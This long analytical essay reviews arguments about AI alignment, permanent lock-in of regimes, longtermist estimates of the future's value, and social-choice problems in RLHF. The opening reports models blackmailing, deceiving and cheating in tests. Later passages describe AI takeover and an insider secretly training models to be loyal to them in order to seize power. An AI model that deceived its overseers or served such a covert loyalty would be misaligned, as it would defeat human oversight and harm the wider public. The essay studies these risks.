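However, a model can understand human values without acting on them. In tests designed to bring out bad behaviour, models have blackmailed, deceived and cheated. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to fail once they are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. By September, Hanson was comparing a few AIs that had recently gone wild to teenage joy-riders, and acknowledged that they had worried many people. The good behaviour of current models is evidence against the idea that an AI's goals will be more or less random. It is much weaker evidence about how a system that could take over the world would behave, since no current model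 has had a good chance of doing so.

### How AI could make a regime permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This wouldn't require an AI takeover or a superintelligent AI. The AI would only have to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

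Past regimes have ended for reasons that might no longer apply. Foreign enemies destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Rulers grow old and die, and their successors want different things. New technology changes how people live and what they value, and soldiers or officials sometimes join a rebellion. An institution that ran on AI could avoid most of this, because the AI systems running it would not age or have ambitions of their own.

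Such an institution would first have to preserve its values exactly. People still read the Bible, but nobody can ask its authors what they would think of a technology they never heard of. With AGI, the founders could store whole minds, either emulations of their own brains or AI systems that had discussed the founders' views with them in great detail. The institution could also correct errors by comparing digital copies. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of getting some piece of data wrong, and the institution uses the majority version, the chance of an error is about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in 100 million. If backups were kept in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

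Storing the values is easier than making sure working systems keep following them. An AI that runs a society has to keep learning, and if its values are spread across many habits of thought, as a person's seem to be, something it learns might change them. The institution could keep checking the systems against the stored originals. When it faced a difficult decision, it could start fresh copies of the stored minds, explain the situation to each in a different way, and have them discuss what to do. It could reset ordinary systems to an earlier state as often as necessary, and give them supervisors who had been exposed to less new information. If certain arguments still threatened the values, it could ban them, and by stopping people from doing philosophy it could indefinitely preserve even values that would not survive philosophical scrutiny.

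Finally, the institution would have to deal with opponents. *AGI and Lock-in* considers assigning one loyal AI to watch each person. It estimates that computing power probably equal to at least one human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output in 2022. But computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade. A decade of similar declines would bring the yearly cost to between about 2% and 120% of 2022 world output. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a regime could probably manage with far less surveillance if it controlled the most destructive weapons and departures into space.

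Settling space might also make the distribution of power at that time permanent, even without a world government. Settled star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, because an attacker must send forces across several light years, while the defender already has the energy and materials of a whole star. If so, whoever settled each system first could keep it for as long as they liked. *AGI and Lock-in* considers attack and defence only when discussing alien civilisations, and leaves open which side would have the advantage.

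In their case for permanence, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about preserving information and resisting attack solid, but are less certain that AI can be kept loyal indefinitely. They also argue only that lock-in is feasible, and admit that hardly anyone may want to build an institution they could never change. Holden Karnofsky, an earlier advocate of the idea, wrote in *Weak point in “most important century”*, on the blog Cold Takes, that lock-in was among the weakest points of his case for thinking this the most important century. He described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". One of the few things it relied on was a set of informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*.

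There are some reasons to expect lock-in anyway. If AI made wars and revolutions happen much faster, rulers might need a very stable system just to survive the rest of their own lives, and they could then extend it with little extra effort. A society might also enter a permanent state by accident. For example, if it had a 1% chance each century of entering a state that nobody could leave, it would have a more than 99% chance of entering one within 500 centuries. But this assumes that nobody ever finds a way to prevent it, and even then, the decisive moment might not come with AI.

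### Obedient AI and seizures of power

Lock-in requires AI that does what its operators want. If researchers never produced such AI, nobody could use it to build a lasting regime, though misaligned AI might well take over instead. In some ways, lock-in needs less alignment research than safety does. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a dominant institution could manage with systems only about as capable as people, because it could stop anyone from using better ones. It could also examine each system slowly and at great expense, and accept AI whose values only roughly matched its own.

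Obedient AI could also help a small group become dominant in the first place. Today, someone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer it and engineers to keep the power on. Many coups fail because enough of those people refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a head of government could replace them with systems that always obeyed. An insider at an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to the insider, then wait for the army to start using them. A company or government well ahead of everyone else in AI could have the world's best planners and hackers working for it alone, which might be enough to take power even without control of an army.

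Intent alignment does not fail in any of these plans, and it did not fail when the authoritarian leader handed society to a system that had learned his goals. Better alignment techniques would make a coup safer for the person behind it, who would no longer have to worry that the AI might keep power for itself. The question "aligned with whom?" therefore becomes more urgent as the technical work succeeds, and the objection to premise 4 becomes stronger. According to that premise, aligned AI will realise the future's value, but AI that is aligned in this sense could equally make a dictatorship permanent.

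This doesn't mean that alignment research is a mistake. An AI could learn to refuse orders to help with a coup, whoever gives them, although someone would have to decide what counts as a coup and who may change the rule. If many groups have equally good AI, they might also keep each other in check, much as Tarsney expects rivals to discourage an AI from seeking power. And people planning a coup with unreliable AI may help it take over for itself, because they have to trust it with weapons when nobody else can supervise it. Progress on intent alignment would reduce that danger, but it wouldn't prevent a well-meaning group from fixing its own norms in place for everyone, or a merely mediocre regime from becoming permanent, which is part of the dispute over Maxipok.

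### Whether human values are any safer

Unlike both accounts, Hanson doesn't think AI is a special threat to the values people have now. As he reads it, the fear is that AIs will come to dominate the world and that their values will drift until the median AI, weighted by power, favours killing everybody. But human values drift too. Most of what people admire in their neighbours comes from culture, not DNA, and Hanson mentions the Aztecs as an example of how alien another culture's values can be. Values have also changed quickly in the last century and a half, as the world economy has doubled about every twenty years. He sees no reason why this process couldn't one day produce a generation that wants to kill many other people, so anyone who fears drift in AI should also fear it in their own descendants.

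Many of the people Hanson has asked about this say that human values change because people reason their way towards moral truth. He answers that nobody can name arguments that both produced most of the recent changes and would have persuaded our ancestors. He also finds it odd to think that carbon minds track moral truth but silicon minds don't. This seems a fair criticism of anyone who trusts cultural change in people without asking how it works. It doesn't show that drift in human values and drift in AI values are equally dangerous, which depends on how fast each happens and whether anyone can reverse it.

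A commenter on the post shares Hanson's fears about human culture but worries more about AI, because it could disempower people long before ordinary cultural drift had gone very far. Suppose values change by about the same amount each time the economy doubles. If AI made the economy double every year instead of every twenty years, a century and a half of change would happen in seven or eight years. People would have much less time to notice that something was going wrong and respond. Hanson accepts that change will probably speed up once AIs dominate the world, but thinks this is many decades away.

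In an addition to his post, he replies that people who worry about speed should worry just as much about "ems", emulations of human brains, which could also change very fast. One can agree, since a society of ems that went through centuries of cultural change in a few years might be very dangerous for everyone else. The reply shows that speed doesn't distinguish humans from machines, but it gives no reason to think that fast drift is harmless.

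The commenter also doubts that the middle of the range is what matters. AIs that want to kill everyone have to succeed only once, while those defending humanity have to win every time. But the same is true of human extremists with powerful enough weapons, so people and AI differ here only in degree.

Reversibility makes a bigger difference. When human values have changed, the next generation has still been able to change them again. A regime that checked every decision against stored copies of its founders would remove that ability. Hanson could answer that such a regime is impossible because AI values, like human values, are spread over many parts and will drift as those parts change. If he is right, the case for permanent lock-in is much weaker, and people who expect AI values to drift out of control need to explain how AI could also hold values fixed for millions of years.

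They might explain it by saying that drift is a danger mainly in the early years, before anyone has learned to build stable systems. But a takeover could be irreversible even if AI values never stabilized. If an AI killed everyone, humanity would remain extinct even if the AI's values later changed so that it condemned the killing.

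## Whether aligned AI is enough for a near-best future

According to premise 4, the future's value would come about if alignment succeeded and no AI ever took power from people. MacAskill expects that most of that value would still be missing, even though the future might be wonderful compared with today.

### Surviving and flourishing

In a supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Philip Trammell write the expected value of the long-term future as a product:

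expected value ≈ S × F.

S, for surviving, is the probability that nothing happens this century to make the future nearly worthless. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if nothing does. Extinction is worth 0, and the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1.

MacAskill puts the chance that humanity survives (S) above 80%, and the expected value of the future if it does (F) below 10% of the best achievable. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the future's expected value is 8% of the best achievable. Eliminating the risk to survival would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible, while leaving the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

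The gap in flourishing is larger than the gap in survival only if F is lower than S. For example, if S is 80% and survivors would achieve 90% of what they could, ending the risk would add 0.18 to the future's expected value, while perfecting what survivors achieve would add only 0.08.

A misaligned takeover mostly affects S, because MacAskill and Trammell assume that it would usually destroy nearly all value. A dictatorship that runs on obedient AI mostly affects F, because the future it produces could be worth almost nothing or a great deal, depending on the dictator. If F is 10%, premise 4 is false as stated, since a civilisation that kept control of its AI would on average miss nine-tenths of the value. Alignment could still be a leading priority, since a tenth of an enormous future is far better than nothing. But anyone who puts alignment ahead of everything else has to explain why the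 other 0.72 is out of reach.

### How a rich and peaceful future could fall short

*No Easy Eutopia*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, is the part of the series that defends a low F. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and hardly any animal or digital being suffers. Most people would probably call this close to ideal.

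A near-best future is one that achieves most of the achievable value, which means more than 0.5 on the scale above. (Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "mostly-great" and keep "near-best" for 0.9 and over.) Common-sense utopia fails this test only if a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit it isn't intuitively obvious that the gamble is better, but they conclude that it probably is.

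One of their reasons is historical. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, cruel punishments and the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Tens of billions of farmed animals now live in misery each year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People with different values also see a catastrophe in the present. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. If severe flaws have been normal so far, a richer civilisation may well have some too.

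Many of these flaws would not make anyone unhappy. People who fill the galaxy with art, friendship and striving will have wasted resources if pleasure is all that matters, because those resources could have supported far more bliss. Filling the galaxy with blissful machines would be a waste if friendship and knowledge matter for their own sake. A civilisation might stay small because people who never exist can't object, or ban its most valuable goods because they seem unnatural. It might give digital beings too few rights, or so many that they outvote humans on everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which choices are right, but they say there is often no safe option that most reasonable views would accept.

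They suggest that value behaves like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a future of happy, free clones could be worth very little because it lacks diversity. A toy model has five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a future's score is their product. The average factor is 0.5, but the average score is only 0.03. About one future in a thousand scores above 0.48. If 0.48 counts as the best feasible score, a future at the 75th percentile achieves 7% of it, and fewer than 2% of futures achieve half of it.

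Someone could reject the assumptions behind these figures. If value is the average of the factors, the typical future scores 0.5. If the factors multiply, but a civilisation that cares about them averages 0.9 on each, the product averages 0.59. The toy model shows how much value a single failure can remove, but the very low average comes from assuming that nobody tries to improve the factors.

### Which theories of value make the target narrow

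On an unbounded theory such as total utilitarianism, doubling the resources put to the best use doubles the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that never left the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. A near-best future would require people to spread out and to put most of the resources into whatever produces the most value, or something nearly as good.

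Putting a ceiling on value makes common-sense utopia near-best only if the ceiling is low and applies to the difference humanity makes. If it applies to the whole universe instead, and the universe contains a vast number of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only very slightly. Any smooth value function is nearly linear over such a small range, so the theory ranks humanity's options much as an unbounded theory would.

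Even then, it matters how bad things are counted under the theory. Suppose that good and bad each have a limit of the same size, and that a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the limit on good. A civilisation that filled 10²² star systems perfectly except for one part in 10²² that went bad would contain one star system's worth of misery. That would take it halfway to the limit on bad, so its total value would be at most half the maximum.

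A near-best future is much easier to reach under a theory that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling on value. However, such a theory implies that a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would be worth no more than extinction, and that adding one happy star system would make that future near-best. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these implications strange enough to doubt the theory. Someone sure that common-sense utopia is nearly ideal might find them less strange than preferring a gamble on extinction.

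Being unsure which theory is right doesn't settle whether common-sense utopia is near-best. Suppose two theories give it a value of 0.8, a third, unbounded theory gives it 0.0001, and a person finds all three equally likely. The average is 0.53, just enough to be near-best. But that assumes the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill think more is at stake on the unbounded theory, which would pull the average down. They also consider only theories that can compare every possible future, and acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption. A critic who thinks many good futures are incomparable may deny that there is a best one.

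### Maxipok and the all-or-nothing future

Maxipok, Bostrom's rule about avoiding existential catastrophe, gives no reason to improve a future that would have avoided catastrophe anyway. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that this makes sense only if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we do can bring about one in between. They call this assumption Dichotomy.

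To show how Maxipok can go wrong, they imagine that small terrorist groups have bioweapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently reduce diversity and increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If a surviving future without the government is worth 1, forming the government gives a certain value of 0.95, and not forming it gives an expected value of 0.99. Under Maxipok, the government should be formed, although on these figures that is better only if it removes an extinction risk of more than 5%.

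The figures assume that the danger lasts for one century. If terrorists posed the same 1% risk in every century, a world without the government would have less than a 95% chance of surviving six centuries, and over a very long future the government would be a much better option. Still, the example shows that reducing existential risk can require sacrificing other things of value, which Maxipok does not account for.

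One of the three main arguments for Dichotomy is Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best path. MacAskill and Assadi offer the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of changing his mind. They see no reason why staying in power for a very long time should make him good.

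A low ceiling on value would also support Dichotomy if most surviving civilisations got close to it, but the ceiling would have to be high enough that we haven't nearly reached it already. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that badness has a floor, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Without a floor, bad futures would spread over an enormous range instead of clustering near zero. If common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling, the worst feasible future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a one-in-10²² chance of that future would then give human survival negative expected value, a result that few people who follow Maxipok would welcome.

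The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might be at least a thousand times better than nearly every other likely use, so any civilisation that missed it would achieve almost nothing. In support, more than half of the respondents to one survey rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of light and sound grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi offer a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten years of nothing much. Few people would clearly prefer the three days, though we may be bad at imagining them. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. Even if the best use is that much better, different groups may divide up space, and if those who pursue the best use control 30% of it, the future achieves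 about 30% of its possible value.

Some readers of *Against Maxipok*, the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended Maxipok. One pointed out that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which can fail in cases like the world government and still serve people better than the alternatives. The same commenter proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most permanent changes for the worse leave less than 10% of the possible value and so count as existential catastrophes.

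This second point could change S and F considerably. MacAskill and Trammell treat a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.001 of zero. Suppose that one surviving future in ten achieves nearly everything, and the other nine achieve 1%. The average is then about 11%, close to MacAskill's figure. But a permanent loss of 99% is surely drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Counting those nine futures as catastrophes lowers S from 80% to 8% and raises F to nearly 100%, which leaves almost all the room for improvement in S. MacAskill and the defenders of Maxipok may therefore disagree more about where to draw the line between surviving and flourishing than about what to do.

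Another commenter argued that if a vast number of groups divide up space, their successes and failures will average out, so the main thing is to survive until then. That would follow if nothing affected all the groups at once, but the rules for dividing up space might affect them all.

### Whether people would converge on the right values

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people with advanced AI would aim at the best future as engineers aim at flight. Hardly any arrangement of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers design them to. To aim at the best future, people would have to find out what makes a future good and care enough to act on it. Many readers of early drafts surprised Moorhouse and MacAskill by thinking that even a global dictator would have a good chance of doing both.

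People agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for nearly any goal, so this is weak evidence that people share the same goals. Once everyone is healthy and rich, a person who values pleasure and a person who values getting what they want may try to create very different kinds of lives. Some moral agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People have also hardly begun to reflect on their values, and views that are similar now may become very different after much more reflection.

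The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy may not show that societies move towards moral truth, because we judge past values by our own, so history would look like progress to us whichever way values had changed. Much of the change also came from people who protested on their own behalf. Chickens, people who will never exist, and digital minds designed to enjoy servitude can't do that.

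Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which cause much moral disagreement. But politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose AI advisers the same way. Even someone who asks for open-ended advice may reject the answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the adviser's task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

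If moral realism is true, some moral claims are correct regardless of what anyone thinks, and good advisers might lead everyone to believe them. But the truth would probably strike most people as strange, and they may accept it without being motivated to act on it. If believing it does motivate people, those who like their present lives have a reason to avoid learning it.

If there are no such facts, a good future might be whatever a person would prefer after reflecting in the way they think best. People would then find it easier to act on their conclusions, but they would have little reason to reach the same ones. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experience is best, out of a vast range that no human has ever had. A shared human nature is unlikely to settle such a precise question.

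If there are no moral facts, F has no single value, because the same future could achieve 90% of what one person would want on reflection and 1% of what another would. MacAskill accepts that an anti-realist can read "the correct moral view" as "the preferences I'd have" after ideal reflection. But then his estimate of F is relative to his own values, and a reader with different values needs a separate estimate.

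A commenter on *Against Maxipok* is more hopeful about people who want to do whatever is best but are unsure what that is. They can treat each other's opinions as evidence, and theorems about rational agreement suggest their beliefs will converge as they pool what they know. But the best-known theorems assume everyone has the same prior probabilities, and people with very different moral intuitions may not.

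Wealth could make people act better without changing their beliefs. Selfish wants are usually easier to satisfy than moral ones, so a person who cares even slightly about doing good might, with a billion times today's income, spend nearly all of it on others. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that spending would shift towards the wants that are hardest to satisfy, but those could also be selfish, such as collecting galaxies or building endless shrines to oneself. They estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year on their $16 trillion, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of those earnings.

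People might also create a near-best future without aiming for it, as butchers and bakers feed a city by earning a living. This would work only if what is best for the decision-makers is also best overall. If the best possible lives belong to beings very unlike them, they would have no selfish reason to create those beings.

### Moral trade

Six per cent of the accessible universe contains more than a billion galaxies, so a minority with good values might achieve a lot even with a share that small. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely way to reach a near-best future is moral trade, in which groups with different values each get more of what they think matters.

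Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the utilitarians all the other galaxies within reach. The majority would lose nothing they care about, and the utilitarians would give up about one part in 20 billion, so each group would get a future that is almost perfect by its own standards. The utilitarians might get this deal even if they started with little power, by offering the majority things they value more than distant galaxies, such as resources that are close to home or available sooner. Groups can sometimes share the same resources too. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. Superintelligent systems would make such deals easier to find and enforce.

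Trade helps much less when groups all want as many resources as possible for different purposes. For example, two religions that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer environmentalists. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in 1,000 had the right sort of altruistic aims, they would make up about 1% of the people who always want more resources. If everyone in that larger group had an equal share and trade didn't help, the future would have about 1% of the value it could have had, assuming the correct moral theory is unbounded.

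If a few people hold all the power, it is also less likely that any of them will bring the right values to the bargaining. A majority could also vote to ban goods that a minority prizes. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill gives the example of laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as banning the best things money can buy.

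### How threats can undo the gains

A group can also bargain by threatening to do something that others hate. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. She could commit to mistreating huge numbers of them unless he hands over some of his galaxies. Whether he refuses and the animals suffer, or gives in and loses resources he would have used well, the world is worse by his standards than if Alice had never existed. People with good values may be especially vulnerable, because they are less likely to make threats themselves.

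Spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could ruin the future. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, MacAskill estimates that, allowing for moral uncertainty, bad things such as suffering should get roughly four to ten times the weight of good things such as happiness. Suppose the weight is ten, and value is measured on a scale where extinction is 0 and spending all resources well is 1. A civilisation that spent 95% of its resources well and 5% on carrying out threats would then achieve 0.95 − 0.50, or 0.45. If it spent 10% on threats, the total would be −0.10, which is worse than extinction.

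Moorhouse and MacAskill work out what trade would achieve on different theories of value:

| Theory of value | Near-best future if nobody carries out threats? | If some people do? |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | Unlikely, unless other groups' aims fit well with it | Unlikely |
| Low ceiling, good and bad counted separately | Likely | Unlikely |
| Low ceiling, bad subtracted from good first | Likely | Likely, unless bad things weigh heavily |

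They conclude that preventing threats is worth a lot of effort and some sacrifice. But they are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, and they haven't studied the subject in depth. Little research on threats is public, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them.

MacAskill put F below 1% in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Some arguments about convergence and trade later brought him closer to 10%, and after analysing them further he settled on 5–10%. He is comfortable saying that F is above 1% only if he leaves aside s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. With S at 80%, the gap in flourishing is about 400 times the gap in survival if F is 1%, 76 times if F is 5%, and 36 times if F is 10%. His greater optimism about how well survivors would do therefore strengthens the case for ensuring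 survival.

### The case for putting survival first

Someone very pessimistic about survival can accept MacAskill's estimate of F and still think survival is the larger problem. If humanity has a 5% chance of surviving and F is 10%, making survival certain would add 0.095 to the future's expected value, while raising F to 100% would add 0.045.

Most people with less extreme views would argue against prioritizing flourishing over survival on grounds of tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would bring. MacAskill thinks this is the strongest argument against his position, and it stops him from confidently ranking flourishing above survival. Companies and foundations can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research without anyone's permission. Fair rules about digital minds or distant galaxies would probably require international agreement, and people might oppose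 them out of self-interest. Some of the problems also arise later, so early work could turn out to be irrelevant.

People already place a high value on survival. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce their own risk. By that measure, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. MacAskill and Trammell take this as a sign that survival will attract more attention as the danger becomes obvious, leaving flourishing relatively neglected. But it also suggests that people who warn about extinction will find it easier to get action on it.

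They estimate that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times larger than that of survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but that work on it is 10 to 100 times less tractable. Together, these estimates imply that work on flourishing is 10 to 1,000 times more valuable, yet they conclude only that it is at least comparable in value. That caution seems sensible, since all three figures are guesses. If work on flourishing is 100,000 times less tractable, work on survival is more valuable. Their main reason for optimism is that ten years ago work on AI takeover also looked hopeless to them, and it became tractable once people had done the research and built organisations.

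They also argue that saving the world is worth less than it looks, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and F averages only 1.9%. On these figures, preventing catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what the 10% average suggests. The same reasoning applies to alignment if the societies most likely to lose control of AI are also most likely to misuse it when they keep control.

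If values don't converge, someone who wants a near-best future by their own standards seems to have a reason to seek power. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a person who became a hundred times more powerful over a lifetime might add about a millionth of the best feasible value, by that person's standards. If values do converge, the same person could do more good by raising the chance of survival by slightly over one part in 100,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is achievable, so they recommend acting mainly on the assumption that values converge.

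Survival is also much easier to agree on. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks the US, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it far harder to agree to make any particular values permanent. People who would help prevent extinction may oppose an attempt to improve the future if they dislike the values behind it. MacAskill wants to avoid that conflict by working towards a society that can work out how to reach a near-best future, without anyone deciding now what that future should be.

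## What "human values" leaves undecided

A society that puts off deciding what the best future would be still has to give its AI systems something to follow in the meantime. According to premise 4, they should follow human values, but people disagree about values. This doesn't show that nobody's values are better than anyone else's, since some people may be wrong. Disagreement is still a problem for the premise, even if there are moral truths and somebody knows them. As Gabriel points out, developers can't align a machine with moral truth directly, only with some set of beliefs about what is right, and people who reason carefully and in good faith still hold different beliefs.

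"Human values" could mean the values that everyone holds. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that there are practically no such values, except perhaps ideals such as justice and welfare, which are too general to determine what a machine should do. If the phrase means the values of a particular group, everyone else needs a reason to want those values carried out, possibly for millions of years. If it means a combination of everyone's values, somebody has to choose how to combine them, and different methods favour different people. Premise 4 looks obvious mainly because readers can take "human values" to mean the values they already accept.

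### Six things an AI could follow

Even a single person's wishes leave the target unclear. Gabriel lists six things an AI might follow. Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant to find the cheapest care home for her father:

| What the AI follows | What it does | Why that may be a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Picks the lowest price in the country, at a home 300 miles away with terrible inspection reports | A literal request leaves out most of what she cares about |
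| Expressed intentions | Picks the cheapest decent home in her town, which is what she meant | People sometimes intend harmful or badly informed things |
| Revealed preferences | Picks a cheaper decent home two hours away, because she has visited her father only twice in three years | The same behaviour fits many explanations, and she may have been working nights |
| Informed preferences | Picks a dearer home with a dementia ward, which she would want if she knew he would soon need one | Someone can be fully informed, reason well and still have cruel aims |
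| Interests | Picks a home on her own street, because seeing him often would be good for her, though she would never choose it | What is good for her may be unfair to somebody else |
| Values | Asks her father, who can still decide for himself and wants to stay in his own house | People disagree about what is right |

Intent alignment stops at the second row, while premise 4 needs something closer to the last. Gabriel also worries about learning from behaviour. People who have had hard lives often learn to want less, so an AI that gave them what they seemed to want could keep them deprived. Emergencies are also rare, so there is little behaviour to learn from in some of the cases where mistakes matter most.

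He prefers the last target, partly because moral principles can accommodate the others. An AI could, for instance, follow people's instructions unless doing so would harm someone else. But the last row of the table already relies on a controversial principle, that an old man who is still competent should decide where he lives. Many people think a daughter ought to take her father into her own home, and they would think an assistant was wrong to even start comparing care homes.

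### Why averaging doesn't remove disagreement

An obvious way to handle disagreement is to combine everyone's views and follow the result. AI companies already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a program called a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the company trains its language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes RLHF as an implicit voting rule.

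Averaging people's values can produce an answer nobody wants. If half of people think a frail father should live with his daughter and half think he should keep his own house, averaging their views could mean he spends half of each week in each place, which might suit no one. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns that a single moderate answer can hide several groups whose values are incompatible.

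*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example of how combining views can go wrong even when there is a clear majority. Two of five people rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Standard RLHF behaves roughly like the Borda count, a points system in which a first place earns two points and a second place one. Red gets seven points, blue six and green two, so red wins although three of the five people put blue first. Without green, which everyone ranks below red, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two.

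Under other assumptions about how people rate the answers, the same training does follow the majority, according to work cited in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). However, a majority may not have consistent preferences to follow. Suppose people have to choose among three policies for advanced AI. Under A, an AI does whatever its user asks. Under B, it puts the laws of the user's country first, and under C, it follows one charter for the whole world. Three groups of equal size rank them as follows:

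- Group 1: A, B, C
- Group 2: B, C, A
- Group 3: C, A, B

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so every policy loses to another by two to one. A points system produces a three-way tie. Voting in rounds produces a winner, but the winner depends on the order. If A faces B first, for example, A wins and then loses to C. The policy left out of the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose any of the three.

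A reward model can't represent these majorities either. It gives each option a single number, and no three numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's preferences only if they contain no such cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result that cycles become almost certain with a large enough pool of raters, but this must depend on how much the raters differ, because no cycle can occur if nearly everyone ranks the options the same way.

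The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. Take any rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, whatever the individual rankings happen to be. It can't satisfy all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
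- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

The points system breaks the second condition because adding green changed the order of red and blue. Majority voting meets all three conditions, but it can fail to give a consistent ranking, as with the AI policies.

So there is no neutral way to aggregate human values, and anyone who proposes to do it has to say which of Arrow's conditions they would give up. But the theorem doesn't show that people's actual preferences will produce a cycle. If everyone places the options on the same line, say from most to least user control, and prefers options nearer to their own favourite, majority voting gives a consistent result. The theorem also uses only rankings, not how strongly people hold them. If policy C would ruin group 1 while the other groups hardly cared, that could be a good reason to reject C, but someone would have to compare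 the groups' losses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* calls results like Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for alignment.

A society could also draw lots instead of ranking the policies. Giving each policy a one-in-three chance treats the groups equally and seems a reasonable way to settle minor questions. It is less attractive for an irreversible choice, since two-thirds of people would prefer some other policy whichever one was drawn.

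### How much people disagree

These examples would matter little if people mostly agreed. The largest body of evidence on whether they do comes from the World Values Survey, which for decades has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morality. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) used the survey's 2017–2022 round to compare answers from 59 countries. On a measure where 0 means groups gave the same mix of answers, the average difference between countries was 0.478, compared with 0.214 between men and women, 0.272 between age groups, 0.281 between income groups and 0.288 between levels of education.

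Countries' values have diverged over the past four decades, according to survey research summarised in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026). Individualism rose almost everywhere, but much faster in some places than in others, and several former Soviet countries moved back towards traditional values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. This is some evidence against expecting moral convergence soon, but it is little evidence of what people would believe after long reflection.

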